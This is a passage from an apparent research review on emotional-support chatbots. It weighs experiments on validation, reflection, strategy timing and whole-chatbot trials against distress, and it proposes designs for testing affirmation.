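Clients were also more likely to extend than to defend after a challenge if they had responded well to earlier challenges in the session, and less likely if they had reacted badly to earlier support or challenges. Li and colleagues therefore advise counsellors to deal with a negative reaction before challenging again.

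The counsellors chose when to challenge clients, and they did so more as sessions went on. The 4.77% therefore probably understates how often clients would object to a chatbot that offered new interpretations without regard to timing. It is also only an association, because counsellors may have challenged the clients who were most stuck, and those clients may have been more inclined to argue.

### Choosing strategies at random

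An experiment can separate the effect of a strategy's timing from that of its frequency by selecting strategies at random. Liu and colleagues did this in 2021 with two versions of a small chatbot, both trained on ESConv. Before each reply, one version predicted a suitable strategy from the conversation, while the other drew one at random, with probabilities matching how often each strategy appears in ESConv.

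People chatted with both versions and compared their support. In 100 comparisons, they preferred the version that chose its strategies 56 times and the random one 36 times, with the rest tied. The version that chose its strategies was also ahead for helping people explore their problem (54 to 37) and for useful suggestions (48 to 27). Its lead for comforting (47 to 39) could easily be due to chance.

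The two versions used a similar overall mix of strategies, so the preference probably came mainly from how well the strategies fitted the conversation. But people also found the version that chose its strategies more fluent, by 53 to 35. A small model may write an awkward sentence when it has to give information where a question would be more natural, and people may have disliked the awkwardness more than the poor timing.

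The experiment provides little evidence about today's models. Its chatbot had about 90 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and no current chatbot chooses its strategies at random. Knowing that sensible timing beats random timing doesn't help a developer decide which of two sensible replies is better. The comparisons also measured preference rather than relief, and Chi and colleagues found that endorsement can differ even when helpfulness ratings are similar.

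### Trials that change what a chatbot does

Few newer trials vary a single strategy. Li and Shih (2026) come closest in *Managing Anger*. US workers described a recent incident at work that had made them angry, then discussed it over five rounds of messages. An AI wrote the replies, offering either reframing alone or reframing with validation. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, and others believed it was a person.

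Participants who knew the help came from an AI considered it more effective when it included validation. They got one version at random, so this is much better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation across sessions. But the validating version also named the participant's emotion, which is reflection, and expressed a shared feeling, so the effect may not come from validation as defined here.

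Li and Shih also asked participants what their partner had done. Only 62% of those who received validation chose "Validating and mirroring my emotions" over "Being neutral". An instruction to validate, or even an annotator's label, therefore doesn't guarantee that the user will notice any validation.

Other experiments had different results. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) summarises five studies with 1,233 participants, in which people and language models wrote messages about everyday upsets. Adding or removing validation made no difference to how helpful the messages were. Specific, practical guidance improved how people felt, whether a person or a language model had written it.

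The findings may conflict less than they seem to. The Manchester researchers used messages rather than five-round conversations, and they didn't tell participants whether a person or an AI had written them. Validation may matter more to someone who knows the sender is a machine and doubts that it has understood. The practical guidance also included breathing exercises and step-by-step reframing, so the result is better evidence for being specific than for choosing suggestion over other strategies.

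#### Reflections for smokers

*A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested four early versions of MIBot on 349 smokers. The first version asked five questions about smoking and answered each reply with "Thank you". The others added reflections written by a language model. A week later, smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by 1.0 points on an 11-point scale with the first version and by 1.2 to 1.3 points with the others.

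Most of the gain in confidence therefore came without any reflections. Smokers found the later versions more empathic, but none of the four changed the number of quit attempts. Brown and colleagues tested the versions on separate groups at different times without assigning people at random, so even the small advantage for reflections could be due to who took part. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 153 people used a chatbot with or without motivational interviewing. Motivation to quit rose with both versions, and people found them about equally empathic.

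#### Whole chatbots

Many trials compare a whole chatbot with something else, so it is hard to tell which strategy helped. Menzel and Schimpf (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults to a survey followed by one session with a reframing chatbot, or to the survey alone. Among those who completed the follow-up a week later, breakup distress had fallen 0.70 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in the survey-only group. A smaller difference remained after a month.

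This is good evidence that the session helped, but people in the chatbot group also spent time writing about the breakup and receiving attentive replies. To show that reframing helped, the researchers would need to compare the chatbot with one that held equally long conversations but didn't use reframing.

Trials comparing one chatbot with another have found less evidence of benefit. Kuta, Novak and Zidkova (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 people to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, a general-purpose chatbot or no intervention for three weeks, and found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), 30 people brought a problem to either an emotionally sensitive chatbot or an insensitive one. Negative emotion fell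 in both groups, with no significant difference between them. However, with about 15 people per group, the researchers could have reliably detected only a very large difference, of around one standard deviation.

A trial of affirmation would need two versions of the same current chatbot, with instructions that differ only in whether to acknowledge something specific the user has done well. Annotators could label a sample of replies to check that the versions differed in affirmation but not in length or number of suggestions. To reliably detect a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but worthwhile if it costs nothing, the researchers would need about 400 people per version, more than any of these trials had.

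Researchers could also study timing by having the chatbot randomly include or leave out an affirmation in its next reply each time a user expressed distress. They could then compare what users wrote next, and how distressed they said they were, after replies with and without an affirmation. Because the choice would be random, good news from the bank would be equally likely to come before either kind of reply.
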